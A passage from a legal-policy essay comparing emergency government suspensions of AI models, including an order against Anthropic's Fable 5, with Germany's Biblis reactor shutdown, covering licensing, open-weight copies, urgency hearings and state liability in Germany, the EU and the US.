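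The two readings so far leave out how an emergency order could affect companies' cooperation with the government. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the government has tools to limit the spread of their models. That may make them more cooperative before a release. But a company may share less about its safety problems if it believes the government acts without evidence or singles it out. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* criticised the American order for lacking published criteria and for hitting a company already in a legal dispute with the administration. The German utilities, by contrast, were all subject to the same public policy.

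### Where the comparison with a reactor weakens

Biblis had a licence, and much of the argument about section 19(3) concerned how far that licence protected RWE. The AI Act does not require a licence for general-purpose models, so a developer cannot object that the state has already approved its model and accepted the remaining risk. An authority therefore has more freedom to act on known risks, though it must still respect proportionality and the freedom to conduct a business.

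The lack of licensing also makes the authority's work harder. Hesse could have based its suspicion on one of the accidents that German rules required a reactor to control, but AI models have no comparably settled list. An authority might have good reason for concern and still struggle to say which standard the model had failed to meet.

A reactor also stays in one place, whereas copies of an AI model can spread once its developer publishes the weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then keep running a copy, and a recall cannot retrieve them all. Anthropic could disable Fable 5 within hours because customers used it through the company's own service. In the hypothetical suspension, hospitals could lose the hosted models while an attacker continued to use a downloaded one. The developers of the hosted models would then question whether the suspension was suitable at all, and the Commission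 would need to show that it still prevented a substantial part of the harm.

Harm from an AI model could spread before an authority could complete even a 48-hour hearing. An agent that is attacking computers is much more like a leaking pipe than like Biblis in March 2011, and the urgency exception exists for such cases. But the exception covers an attack in progress more easily than a three-month suspension of models that have not been involved in one. An authority may therefore need to issue a very short first order, then a second one with better support.

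Hosted models are also easier to switch back on than reactors. Großmann could point to the time and expense of restarting a nuclear plant, but a developer can often restore access within a day. A mistaken suspension therefore does less harm if the authority reviews it quickly. In Germany, a developer that stayed offline after suing and then claimed its full losses from the state would also find it harder to explain why it had not restored access.

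Liability rules differ most outside Germany. The duty to go to court before claiming damages comes from the German Civil Code, while EU courts apply a more flexible duty to limit one's losses to similar conduct. In the United States, the federal government is generally immune from damages claims over its officials' discretionary decisions. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts export control decisions from the usual statutory rules on judicial review, which leaves companies to argue that an agency exceeded its powers or violated the constitution. An American developer might therefore have less chance of compensation than RWE had, even if it challenged an order immediately.
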